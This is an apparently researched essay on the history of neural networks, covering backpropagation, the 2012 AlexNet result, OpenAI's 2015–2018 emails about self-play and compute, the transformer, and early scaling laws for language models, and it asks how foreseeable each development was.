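With a second layer, it is hard to tell how much each hidden unit contributed to an error in the output. The output error is easy to measure, but the training examples don't show what the hidden units should have done. Backpropagation calculates an error for each hidden unit by working backwards from the output. It multiplies the error of each unit that the hidden unit feeds by the weight of the connection, and adds up the results. It then multiplies the sum by the slope of the hidden unit's response, which measures how much the unit's output changes when its input changes slightly. The result shows which way to adjust the weights leading into the hidden unit.

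This didn't work with the units of the 1960s, whose output jumped from off to on. The slope of that output was zero almost everywhere, so a small change in a weight usually had no effect. A smooth S-shaped response fixed this. Terrence Sejnowski, who built the first important application of backpropagation, told Olazaran that the two responses look very similar but are mathematically "like night to day".

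Olazaran's account includes at least five versions of the idea:

| Date | Who | What they contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s to 1969 | Control theorists, including Lev Pontryagin, Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho | Closely related mathematics for optimal control |
| 1962 | Frank Rosenblatt | The name and the idea of passing errors backwards, but no theory of how well it would work |
| 1974 | Paul Werbos | An equivalent method called "dynamic feedback", in a Harvard thesis |
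| 1985 | David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France | Similar methods for neural networks, developed separately |
| 1986 | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams | The version that other researchers took up |

Werbos had the idea several years before he finished the thesis. By his account, he took it to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and Minsky called it unpromising. Minsky remembered the idea when Olazaran interviewed him, and said he had not thought it practical because it typically needed 100,000 repetitions and could get stuck at a setting that no small change would improve. Werbos's thesis committee wasn't satisfied either, and in the end he applied the method to a political science model of nationalism and communication.

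Repeated invention can be a sign that a discovery was bound to come, but these inventors may not all have been independent. Werbos believed that his idea had reached the others by word of mouth, while Rumelhart said he had never heard of Werbos until well after publishing. Even if they were all independent, Werbos's experience shows that inventing the method wasn't enough to revive the field, because other researchers also had to want it.

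### What replaced symbolic AI

Neural networks did not simply replace symbolic AI when enthusiasm for it collapsed at the end of the 1980s. Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM describes a field that split in many directions, including insect-like robots and programs that "evolved" their own solutions. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. The most influential change was the move to probability, which neural networks did not drive at first. In a 1988 book, Judea Pearl showed how a program could connect beliefs in a "Bayesian network", which is not a neural network, and update their probabilities as evidence arrived.

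Speech researchers had separately adopted statistical methods. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM used hidden Markov models, the method in Sutton's speech example, and by 1984 had a system with a 5,000-word vocabulary. A mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. The group trained on 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust actions. IBM didn't regard this work as AI. By about 1992, statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in much of language processing.

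A historian writing in 2005 could easily have told a story in which probabilistic methods were bound to succeed. Neural networks would have had a small part in it, as they did in the standard AI textbook of 1995, which gave them one of its 27 chapters. Their successes included a Bell Labs network that read handwritten digits, which went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. But most neural network research was done outside the leading AI centres, usually under the name of machine learning, and Haigh judges that it stayed marginal until the 2010s.

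"Abandoned" is also too strong for the 1970s. Researchers in Europe and Japan kept studying neural networks, often as models of the brain. Ordinary modems came to use Widrow's training rule to adapt the receiver to each telephone line. Widrow described the device as a neural network with one neuron.

### Were the sceptics right to leave?

The best argument for the sceptics is that computers in the 1960s were too weak. Marshall Yovits, who had handled Rosenblatt's funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless at the time. Computer memory was very expensive, and a typical neural network has to store all its weights and use nearly all of them for every answer, whereas a hand-written program can reuse a few instructions many times. Useful applications also needed data that hardly existed in electronic form. Bell Labs depended on examples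 from the US Postal Service for its digit reader.

Minsky and Papert, who wrote *Perceptrons*, disagreed about whether earlier computers could have handled backpropagation. Minsky thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it, while Papert said the 1986 experiments were so small that anyone could have done them "without much funding even in the 1960s".

A rough calculation suggests that both had a point, because a small demonstration was possible but a useful product probably wasn't. If a network has 20,000 weights and needs six operations per weight for each example, showing it 100,000 examples takes 12 billion operations. The fastest computers of the mid-1960s could do at least a million operations a second, so this would have taken a little over three hours. But if each of Minsky's 100,000 repetitions means a pass through a thousand examples, the same computer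 would have needed more than four months, and such machines cost millions of dollars.

It was sensible for Widrow to leave neural networks in 1966, when he had an antenna that worked and no way to train a second layer. That doesn't mean the whole field should have left. Unlike a researcher with only one career, a funding agency can support many approaches at once, and a few grants of $50,000 would have been a cheap way to keep looking for a training method.

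At least one person said something like this at the time. In his 1970 review, Block wrote that multilayer perceptrons might be "rich in behavioral possibilities" once the mathematical tools to analyse them became available. He gave no date and had an obvious stake, so this is only modest evidence of foresight. But he named the right kind of network and the right obstacle, and control theorists had already published much of the mathematics needed to train one.

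## Did researchers see the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012 coming?

In October 2012 a neural network won a photograph-labelling contest with far fewer errors than any other entry. Neural networks had been a minority interest for most of the previous fifteen years, yet within about two years most computer vision researchers had switched to them. A few people had long expected deep networks to succeed eventually, and results from 2011 gave others good reason to agree. But nobody seems to have predicted the year, the size of the win or how fast the field would follow.

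### What won the contest

People now call the network AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, who built it at the University of Toronto with Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. It was a convolutional network, much like the ones Yann LeCun had built to read handwritten digits. The main difference was size. AlexNet had 60 million weights, compared with 60,000 in LeCun's 1998 network, according to the journalist Timothy Lee's article *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* in Understanding AI.

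Such a large network needed far more pictures and computing power than LeCun had in the 1990s. The pictures came from ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million photographs in some 22,000 categories, which Fei-Fei Li began at Princeton in 2007. The contest used 1.2 million of them for training, in 1,000 categories. The computing power came from two GPUs, Nvidia chips made for video games. A GPU does many small calculations at once, which suits training a network because most of the calculations can run in parallel.

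Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe how they trained the network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It was too big for one GPU's 3 gigabytes of memory, so they split it across two. They also replaced the S-shaped response function used in the 1980s with one that outputs zero for a negative input and passes on a positive input unchanged. The S-shaped function is nearly flat for large inputs, so backpropagation hardly changes the weights when inputs are large. In a small test, a network with the new function learned six times faster. The full training run went through the pictures about 90 times and took five or six days.

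The biggest danger was overfitting, where a network memorizes its examples and does badly on new ones. A label that picks out one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supplied about 12 million bits to set 60 million weights. To reduce overfitting, the team also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures. They used a new technique called dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each step so that no unit can depend on particular others.

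The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label wasn't among a program's five best guesses.

| Method | Top-5 error in the 2012 contest |
|---|---|
| One network, trained on the contest pictures | 18.2% |
| Average of five such networks | 16.4% |
| Winning entry: those five plus two that had first trained on all of ImageNet | 15.3% |
| Second-best entry | 26.2% |

Averaging and extra pictures therefore account for about 3 points of the 11-point lead, and a single network would still have won by 8 points. Progress before AlexNet had been slow. On the pictures from the 2010 contest, the best published error had fallen from 28.2 percent to 25.7 percent by 2011. Extending that trend by a year gives about 23 percent, but AlexNet got 17.0 percent on the same pictures.

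### Why most specialists expected less

Lee took an AI course at Princeton in the autumn of 2008 and came away thinking that neural networks were a backwater. Many researchers had moved on to support vector machines, which look for the boundary that separates two categories by the widest margin and have a more elegant mathematical theory. LeCun's networks could read cheques, but attempts to use neural networks on larger and more complex pictures had gone badly. Researchers joked that having "neural networks" in the title lowered a paper's chances at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS, now NeurIPS). Lee's impression and the joke both come from later recollections, but they fit with what people were publishing.

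Researchers also had technical reasons for doubt. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, list several beliefs that held the field back. Researchers thought that training would get stuck at a poor setting of the weights, or that the error signal would fade or blow up as it passed back through many layers. They also thought statistical theory implied that a network with too many weights was bound to overfit. The fading signal was a real problem that later techniques largely fixed, while the other two fears proved exaggerated. But this was hard to know in 2008, when nobody had a large deep network that worked well on ordinary photographs.

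In 2012 LeCun complained publicly after a leading vision conference rejected a paper from his group. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their own paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the conference had objected to the use of neural networks on the grounds that they gave no insight into how to design a vision system. This account comes from the side that won the argument, and one rejection is weak evidence because such conferences reject most submissions. The objection also makes some sense if the purpose of the research was to understand vision, since a network that learned everything from examples left its designers with little to explain.

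Some people also doubted the hardware. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that lets programmers use GPUs for things other than graphics. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had weather simulation and oil exploration in mind, not neural networks specifically. By the end of 2008 Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70 percent, though most shares fell heavily that year. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years, so interest in the platform was shrinking when AlexNet was trained on it.

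### The bet on more data

Some researchers had argued for years that the field needed more data. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft tested several learning methods on choosing between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Accuracy was still rising when the training text reached a billion words. They suggested that researchers might do better to put more effort into collecting text and less into refining algorithms. In the 2009 essay "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data", Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less.

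These arguments were clear and were right about the value of data, but they were not forecasts of deep learning. Many of the simple models Halevy and colleagues had in mind relied on counts of words and phrases, so someone fully convinced by the essay could have kept using them.

Li applied a similar idea to pictures and met a lot of resistance. According to her memoir, which appeared long after the project had succeeded, a mentor told her a few months in, "I think you've taken this idea way too far," and advised her to grow with her field rather than leap ahead of it. But the practical objections were serious. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that labeling the pictures with Princeton undergraduates would take more than 18 years. Then Li learned about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, which cut the time to about two years. She had at least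 one senior ally, Kai Li, a computer systems expert who championed the project "when few others did", according to Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*.

ImageNet was presented only as a poster at the 2009 vision conference. Li then turned it into an annual contest, which entries using support vector machines won in both 2010 and 2011. The second contest drew fewer entries than the first, and its winner was barely better than the previous year's. Li wrote that after two such years "it was time to start wondering if we'd lost". Researchers had had the data since 2009, so these results suggest the doubters were right that the popular methods of the time would gain little from it.

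When Li heard that a neural network had won in 2012, her first reaction was disbelief. She wrote that most of her colleagues saw neural networks as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". According to WorkOS's *From data scarcity to abundance* (2026), she said in a July 2026 interview that the designs were already available and that the field's bottleneck was data. Both accounts may be accurate, but the later one makes the next step sound obvious, even though Li herself hadn't expected it.

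### Networks that had already won

The best evidence that people could have foreseen AlexNet comes from IDSIA, a Swiss research institute where Jürgen Schmidhuber led a group. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) trained convolutional networks on GPUs and got the best published results on three standard tests. Their error rates were 0.35 percent on handwritten digits, 2.53 percent on pictures of toys and 19.51 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. They reported that deep networks did better than shallower ones and that ordinary backpropagation was enough to train them.

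Later in 2011 the group won a contest in recognizing traffic signs, with an error rate of 0.56 percent. According to Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, the error rate was twice as high for human test subjects, three times as high for the nearest rival network (which LeCun had co-developed) and six times as high for the best method without a neural network. By February 2012, eight months before the ImageNet result, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) had written in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* that traditional methods could not match people on tasks like these but their networks could.

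Schmidhuber has often complained that the usual history leaves this out. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), he describes AlexNet as a variant of his group's design and counts eight contests that the group had won since 2009. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, he traces GPU training further back, to work by Oh and Jung in 2004. He has an obvious stake, but the group's technical reports have dates on them, and Krizhevsky and colleagues called their own network "somewhat similar" to one of Cireşan's.

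Few people took notice because the results came from narrow tasks. Traffic signs are designed to be easy to tell apart, and Schmidhuber conceded that the task was very restricted and that children were still much better at recognizing things in general. Vision researchers regarded the digits and CIFAR-10 as toy problems. A network that got almost one in five pictures wrong with only ten categories to choose from did not look ready for a thousand categories. Still, someone who read both reports in the spring of 2012 should have given a neural network a real chance of winning a major photograph contest within a few years.

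Hardly anyone acted on that chance. The Toronto team was the first to enter a deep network in the ImageNet contest, so Cireşan's group can't have entered in 2011, although it had the right method and fast code by that January. The group may have had other priorities (it won two contests in analysing medical and biological images in 2012), but its absence hardly suggests that it thought it could win ImageNet by 11 points.

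### Two opinions from 2012

A few weeks before the 2012 breakthrough, the economist Robin Hanson published *AI Progress Estimate*, a report on a conference about uncertainty in AI. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7 percent of its sentences as true and 7.9 percent as describing something important in the video. Hanson guessed that his area of AI had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration, and a few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. At that rate, the rest would take between 180 and 380 years, and he concluded that we probably had at least a century to go.

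Hanson's first respondents were specialists in probability, so they weren't the best people to judge neural networks. But he kept asking researchers from other areas the same question, and nobody reported an acceleration until May 2014. In 2016 Henry Kautz said that progress in language had noticeably accelerated over the previous five years. That would mean it began in about 2011, before any of Hanson's respondents reported it.

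The other opinion is from the month of the contest result. In *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (2012), Andrej Karpathy, a student in Li's lab around this time, discussed a photograph of President Obama secretly pressing his foot on a scale while another man weighs himself. To get the joke, a computer would have to know how scales work, what the man can see, how people feel about their weight and why the onlookers are laughing. Karpathy called the state of the field "pathetic" compared with that task. He mentioned arguments that a lot more data and a clever learning algorithm would be enough, but didn't believe them. He thought computers might also need bodies and years of experience in the world.

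In 2012, some people were already arguing for data and learning, but a well-informed young researcher who knew their argument found it unconvincing. He was right that labelling photographs was a very small part of understanding them, though he was too pessimistic about how far learning from data could go, since current models can explain jokes in photographs without having had a body.

### Who foresaw what

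Hinton later said that in the 1990s, when interest in neural networks had died, he, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, another long-standing supporter, "all knew they were ultimately going to be the answer", according to Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*. This is a very weak prediction, because "ultimately" has no deadline. Their conduct is better evidence, since they kept working on neural networks through years when it did their careers little good. In 2012, before the contest, LeCun, Hinton and Andrew Ng also ran a summer school on deep learning, as IPAM's *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012) mentions.

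Hinton came closest to foreseeing the role of GPUs in the breakthrough. In 2009 his group used CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs, to train a neural network for speech recognition, and the results surprised him. He later said he had told a thousand machine learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards.

But the believers were wrong about part of the method. From 2006 they had put much of their effort into unsupervised pre-training, in which a network first learns from unlabelled data. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2012 that they had left it out of AlexNet to keep their experiments simple, though they expected it to help. Image networks did very well without it over the next few years. The idea was still a good one, and a version of it later became standard for language models.

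The result won over some people at once. After Krizhevsky's talk in Florence in October 2012, LeCun called the result "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". Others in the audience doubted that the method could find objects within a picture, or that other laboratories could reproduce the result. Google bought the Toronto team's company within months for $44 million, and by 2014 all the high-scoring teams in the contest used deep networks. That year a Google network had an error rate of 6.8 percent on a sample of 1,500 pictures, compared with 5.1 percent for a human annotator, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*.

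Krizhevsky and colleagues at Toronto predicted some of this in their 2012 paper, writing that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". They were right about the direction, but progress also took a lot of work that this prediction left out. Leech and colleagues cite an analysis that found two additions essential for getting from the best practice of 2011 to 95 percent accuracy on ImageNet. These were connections that let signals skip layers and a way of keeping signals at a steady size between layers, and researchers published both only in 2015.

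The contest itself probably did a lot to speed adoption. All the entrants had used the same pictures and scoring, so the losers couldn't easily argue that the test was unfair. The Toronto team also released its GPU code, so a sceptic with two gaming cards could try it in a week.

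## What did researchers expect to lead to general AI between 2015 and 2018?

Once deep learning dominated image recognition, a few researchers began to plan for AGI. In December 2015 Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, with AGI as its goal. Their unusually candid emails from the next three years show that they came to think AGI would take enormous amounts of compute, and that they planned to use much of it for programs that compete against copies of themselves.

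### How the emails became public

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the non-profit mission. OpenAI replied with blog posts that quoted old emails, and more came out as court exhibits. Most of these emails appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection on the forum LessWrong whose compiler checked each email against the original. More documents were added to the court file in January 2026, and the technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents. The trial took place in Oakland, California, that spring, and Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* shows Altman arriving at court on 12 May.

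Lawyers picked these documents to win an argument about money and control. GeekWire calls the January exhibits a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI complains that Musk's side took snippets of Brockman's private journal out of context. But OpenAI also chose which emails to publish. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), it used emails from 2017 to show that it had come to need billions of dollars for compute, so emails that stress compute are probably overrepresented. Many were also written to Musk, OpenAI's biggest donor, by people who wanted him to pay for more chips.

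The selection of emails matters less for other technical opinions, because neither side had much to gain in 2024 from showing that OpenAI had once hoped that video games would lead to general AI, and nobody could change what the emails said.

### From missing ideas to bigger experiments

In February 2016 Musk wrote that he was surprised the field was taking so long to "figure out concepts", and that linking many deep networks together sounded like at least a key part of the answer. Sutskever replied that even with concepts solved, researchers would still have to work out how to learn without labels, carry knowledge from one task to another and keep learning over a lifetime. They were also "doing pretty badly with language". He thought AI was out of reach because the field lacked key ideas, which he said come from top people. Computers might also be too slow, he wrote, but nobody could tell.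 He thought large clusters of computers were worth having, though "they play a less important role".

By 12 June 2017 his emphasis had changed. He told Musk that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly," but gave no source for the number. In the past, he explained, a large cluster let a laboratory run many experiments at once, which he considered much less useful, and universities could keep up. Recently several groups had learned to run one experiment across hundreds of chips, so it could be a hundred times bigger than one machine could handle in a similar time. He asked for ten times as many GPUs within one or two months.

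A month later he went further in an email titled "The business of building AGI". He wrote that the past five years had shown that neural networks "were right all along" and had only needed modern hardware. This was an inevitability story, told five years after AlexNet and before any of OpenAI's GPT models. Yet he also wrote that several key ideas were still missing, such as how to build a curious system or one that copes with unfamiliar situations. He now expected hardware to help researchers find those ideas. If they could run the relevant experiments in seven to ten days, he wrote, "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found". He thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware.

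In 2016 Sutskever thought that talented people were the main constraint. In 2017 he still thought talent mattered, but he also thought that talented people would get nowhere with slow computers.

### The bet on self-play

In a June 2017 email, Sutskever called self-play "magical" and a key path to AGI. Self-play is a way of doing reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the ones that led to a reward more likely. The tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard, because a program that never earns a reward has nothing to learn from. In self-play, the program competes against copies of itself, so its opponent is always about as good as it is, and the difficulty rises with its skill. More computers also mean more games to learn from, without anyone having to collect data.

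Sutskever explained why in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which the blog post *Ilya Sutskever* dates to 1 February 2018. In 1992 a program called TD-Gammon learned backgammon by self-play. Its networks had at most 80 hidden units, and the largest played best. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without studying any human games. In about five months, OpenAI's program went from making random moves to beating top professionals at a one-against-one version of Dota 2, a video game normally played by teams of five.

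The step from games to general intelligence was more speculative, as Sutskever said. He theorized that the human brain grew so quickly over the past two million years because our ancestors' survival came to depend on their standing in the tribe. Programs competing in a society might also develop language, negotiation, trade and politics. He admitted that the biggest open question was how to get such programs to do anything useful outside their own world. According to *An observation on self play*, a LessWrong essay that admires his consistency, self-play still hasn't been shown to generalize beyond narrow domains as language models do.

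OpenAI was ready to spend heavily on this idea. In August 2017 Altman told Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, that winning at full five-player Dota would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". The work would need about $300 million of computing at list prices, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft was unimpressed with OpenAI's early work*. Nadella told colleagues that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing. Another executive wrote that the cost made the deal a "non-starter", and OpenAI went to Google instead. In early 2018 Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, recalled that he had seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI when he visited OpenAI a year earlier. The executives were right to doubt that Dota was close to AGI, but none of them suggested language models as a more promising route in the messages GeekWire quotes.

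### Scoring the email of July 2017

Sutskever's July 2017 email is especially useful because it contains many predictions with deadlines. One concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, such as a photo of a cat with a few pixels changed so that the network labels it a truck.

| Prediction | Due | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI completely solves adversarial examples | End of August 2017 | Researchers kept breaking new defences, and nobody has found a complete one | Miss |
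| Robotics is "completely solved" | July 2020 | Robots still can't do most of the physical work that people do | Miss |
| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Systems that learn did this several years later | Right but late |
| AIs consistently win programming contests | July 2020 | In 2025 an OpenAI system solved more problems than any human team at the world final for universities | Right but about five years late |
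| There are convincing chatbots | July 2020 | The best ones could keep up a short conversation, but ChatGPT came only in November 2022 | Partial hit |
| No chatbot passes the Turing test | July 2020 | None did in a rigorous test | Hit |
| Deep learning hardware gets ten times faster every year | 2021 or 2022 | Nvidia's leading chip got about eight times faster in five years | Miss |
| An overnight experiment has "an actual chance" of producing AGI, once someone finds the algorithm | 2021 at the earliest, plus two to four years for the algorithm | No overnight experiment had produced AGI by 2025 | Miss, but heavily hedged |
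| AGI takes less than $10 billion of hardware | No date | It depends on whether one counts a single training run or all the experiments before it | Can't be scored yet |

Only one of Sutskever's predictions clearly came true, and it was that something would not happen. A more generous judge might also count his prediction about proving a theorem. In one sense AI had already done this two decades before the email. In 1996 a conventional program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, which had been open since the 1930s. Sutskever presumably meant a program that learns.

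His shorter-term forecasts were also too early. In June 2017 he expected to solve one-on-one Dota in a month, and it took two. On 20 July he expected a physical robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube in September. OpenAI managed this in October 2019, though the hand still failed on 80% of the hardest scrambles.

Sutskever may have been exaggerating to raise money, since the predictions come just before a list of the chips and staff OpenAI needed. But Musk could check the claim about adversarial examples within seven weeks, and a cynical fundraiser would have chosen a later date. It seems more likely that Sutskever believed what he predicted. If so, he had a good sense of what AI would eventually do but a poor sense of how long it would take. Convincing chatbots and success in programming contests were sensible things to predict in 2017, when neither was close.

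### Two emails from January 2018

On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had helped start OpenAI and by then worked for Musk at Tesla, sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to a leading deep learning conference. It showed Google far ahead, with 83 papers. Musk forwarded the chart to OpenAI's leaders and told them OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure" relative to Google. Brockman and Karpathy each replied that evening.

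Karpathy told Musk he strongly suspected that compute would be necessary "and possibly even sufficient" for AGI. He wrote that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, and that anyone could copy a new one from a published paper almost immediately. He had been much more doubtful in 2012.

Karpathy's practical advice looks mistaken in hindsight. He recommended attaching OpenAI to Tesla because he expected full self-driving to arrive in two or three years and bring in the money, and he couldn't see anything else that might raise capital on Google's scale within a decade. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the next year and more than $12 billion after that. Karpathy was writing to Tesla's chief executive, which may have affected his advice, but he had no obvious reason to misstate his view of compute.

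Brockman agreed about the hardware and wanted custom chips and a massive data centre. For the software, he wrote that OpenAI had "a credible path" in self-play among competing programs, which he thought Dota and AlphaGo had validated. He then listed the field's main achievements of the past five years. Two were complete working systems, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota program. The other eight were advances popular with practitioners, including AlexNet, DeepMind's Atari player, two kinds of machine translation and several ways of generating images or sound.

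The transformer isn't on the list, although Google had published it seven months earlier. Brockman probably didn't leave it out because of rivalry, since he included work by DeepMind, Facebook and Nvidia. The omission suggests that the transformer wasn't the first thing that came to mind when he thought about progress toward AGI. It doesn't prove that he thought little of the design, because he was answering an angry donor late in the evening.

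### What the transformer was for

Google researchers posted the transformer paper on 12 June 2017, the same day Sutskever sent Musk an update on self-play. They wanted to improve machine translation. The leading translation systems used recurrent networks, such as the LSTM in Sutskever's 2014 paper. A recurrent network updates a running summary of the sentence after each word, so it can't process the hundredth word until it has finished the ninety-ninth, and the GPU is idle much of the time.

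Many of these systems also used attention, a method that lets a network use information from particular words it has already processed. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) kept attention and removed the recurrent part. For every word, its network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To calculate how much one word should draw on another, it multiplies the first word's query by the second word's key, number by number, and adds up the results. It divides this score by the square root of the list's length, which keeps long lists from producing extreme scores. It then raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

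In "The dog chased the cart until it got tired", the network might compute scores for "it" of 2 for "dog", 1 for "cart" and 0 for "chased", leaving aside the other words. Raising *e* to these scores gives about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 67, 24 and 9 percent. The network mixes the values of the three words in those proportions, so its new description of "it" draws mostly on "dog". Training adjusts the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values until mixtures like this one help with the task.

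None of these calculations depends on the result for the previous word, so each layer can handle every pair of words at once, as one large multiplication of tables. To train a model to predict text, researchers hide the later words from each position, so the model can make about a thousand predictions in one pass over a thousand-word passage. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the length, so a passage twice as long needs four times as many scores. The trained model also still has to write one word at a time.

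The transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on a standard test of English-to-German translation, more than 2 points above the previous best. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. For English to French, the transformer trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, using a small fraction of the computation that the best earlier systems had needed. A month later, Sutskever wrote that breakthroughs consistently came from models that took seven to ten days to train. OpenAI had 600 GPUs at the time, enough to train 75 such transformers at once.

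"Attention Is All You Need" also applied the transformer to grammatical parsing of English sentences, so the researchers clearly hoped for uses beyond translation. In the conclusion, they planned to extend it to images, audio and video, restrict attention so that it could handle very long inputs, and make it generate output less sequentially. They didn't propose training it on a huge collection of web pages to see what else it learned to do. They may have hoped for more than they wrote, since a translation paper would be an odd place for a claim about AGI, but nothing in the paper suggested that OpenAI should change direction.

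OpenAI had noticed the transformer by early 2018, when it published *Requests for Research 2*, a list of problems for outsiders. Two of the projects use a transformer. In one, researchers would train a model "such as the Transformer" on recordings of ten Atari games, train it a little more on an eleventh, and measure how much the first stage helped and how large the model had to be. This is close to the method behind the GPT models, with video games in place of text. The other is to find a more efficient form of attention, so that a transformer would be practical for reinforcement learning. Another problem on the list is to train snakes by self-play to compete in a video game.

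### Language as one project among several

Predicting text was an old task by then. Gundersen, in *A History of Large Language Models*, traces it to a 2003 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who trained a neural network to predict the next word, and he sees no real conceptual difference between that model and today's. For about a decade afterwards, most practitioners kept using simple counts of short word sequences, because neural networks took weeks to train even on moderate amounts of text. In 2017, the evidence favoured games as the task to scale up, because programs were beating champions at Go and Dota while programs that wrote text soon became incoherent.

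Even so, Sutskever forecast some of what was coming. After his MIT lecture, four months before GPT-1, an audience member called the state of language generation "pretty abysmal" and asked what might help. Sutskever agreed that it was far from great, but said that "simply training bigger, deeper language models will go surprisingly far". He imagined one with a thousand layers and thought computers would be fast enough for it very soon.

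The *Ilya Sutskever* post calls this exchange the most prophetic of the session and the whole talk "remarkably prescient". But Sutskever was answering a question after a lecture that was mostly about other things. He added that something fundamental was missing, because models stop learning once their training ends. Most language models still work that way, and they have improved a lot without the change he thought important. By April he was giving another talk, called "Meta-Learning & Self Play" (Hart, 2018, *Ilya Sutskever's Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018*).

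Progress in games also influenced expectations inside OpenAI. In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about the company, told him that the Dota program's rapid improvement was making people there worry that AGI was closer than they had thought. That December Altman sent Musk another update, which covered Dota first, then robot hands, and only then language, where he hoped for short stories and a good dialogue program in the next year.

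GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion weights, arrived two months later. Radford (2019) reported that it wrote coherent paragraphs and set records on seven of eight language tests without training on their data. It still underfitted its training text, which suggested that a larger model would do better. The following year, OpenAI described the "incredible success" of such models in language in *Image GPT* and trained the same design to complete pictures.

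In November 2017 OpenAI's Greg Brockman wrote in his journal, as a hypothesis, "after robot hand and 5v5, totally diff world". OpenAI achieved both goals in 2019, but neither changed the world much. Its five-player Dota program beat the reigning world champions in April, with a limited choice of characters, and its robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube in October.

Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI between those two events. Years later, Nadella testified that he and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had judged OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models more promising than other approaches. Scott gave a different reason in an email from June 2019, writing that he was "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training models. Both reasons could be true, but only the email was written before the investment succeeded. The email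 also suggests a simpler motive for the deal than the secret knowledge Andrews infers.

Sutskever, Karpathy and Brockman were largely right about compute but largely wrong about which task to scale. A program can become extremely good at Dota by playing against itself, but nothing in the game requires it to know any chemistry or French. Knowing something about almost everything people write about does help a program predict text from the web. Their other idea, that a program could use compute to make its own training data, has since been more successful. From about 2024, companies took language models that had already learned a great deal from text and trained them with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

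## Did scaling laws make large language models foreseeable?

In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published a scaling law that predicts a language model's error from its training compute. Four months later, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and had an error close to the formula's prediction. So GPT-3's error was foreseeable, at least to anyone who trusted the formula that far beyond the data it was fitted to. GPT-3's abilities were much harder to foresee, and people who accepted the scaling law made opposite forecasts about them.

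### What the formula predicts

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens (words and word pieces), then measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model with a loss of 2.3 typically gives the right token a probability of about 10 percent, because *e* to the power of −2.3 is about 0.1.

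When the researchers used the best model size for each amount of compute, the loss *L* followed this formula:

*L* = (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.05

*C* is the compute in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second. Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.891, a cut of about 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

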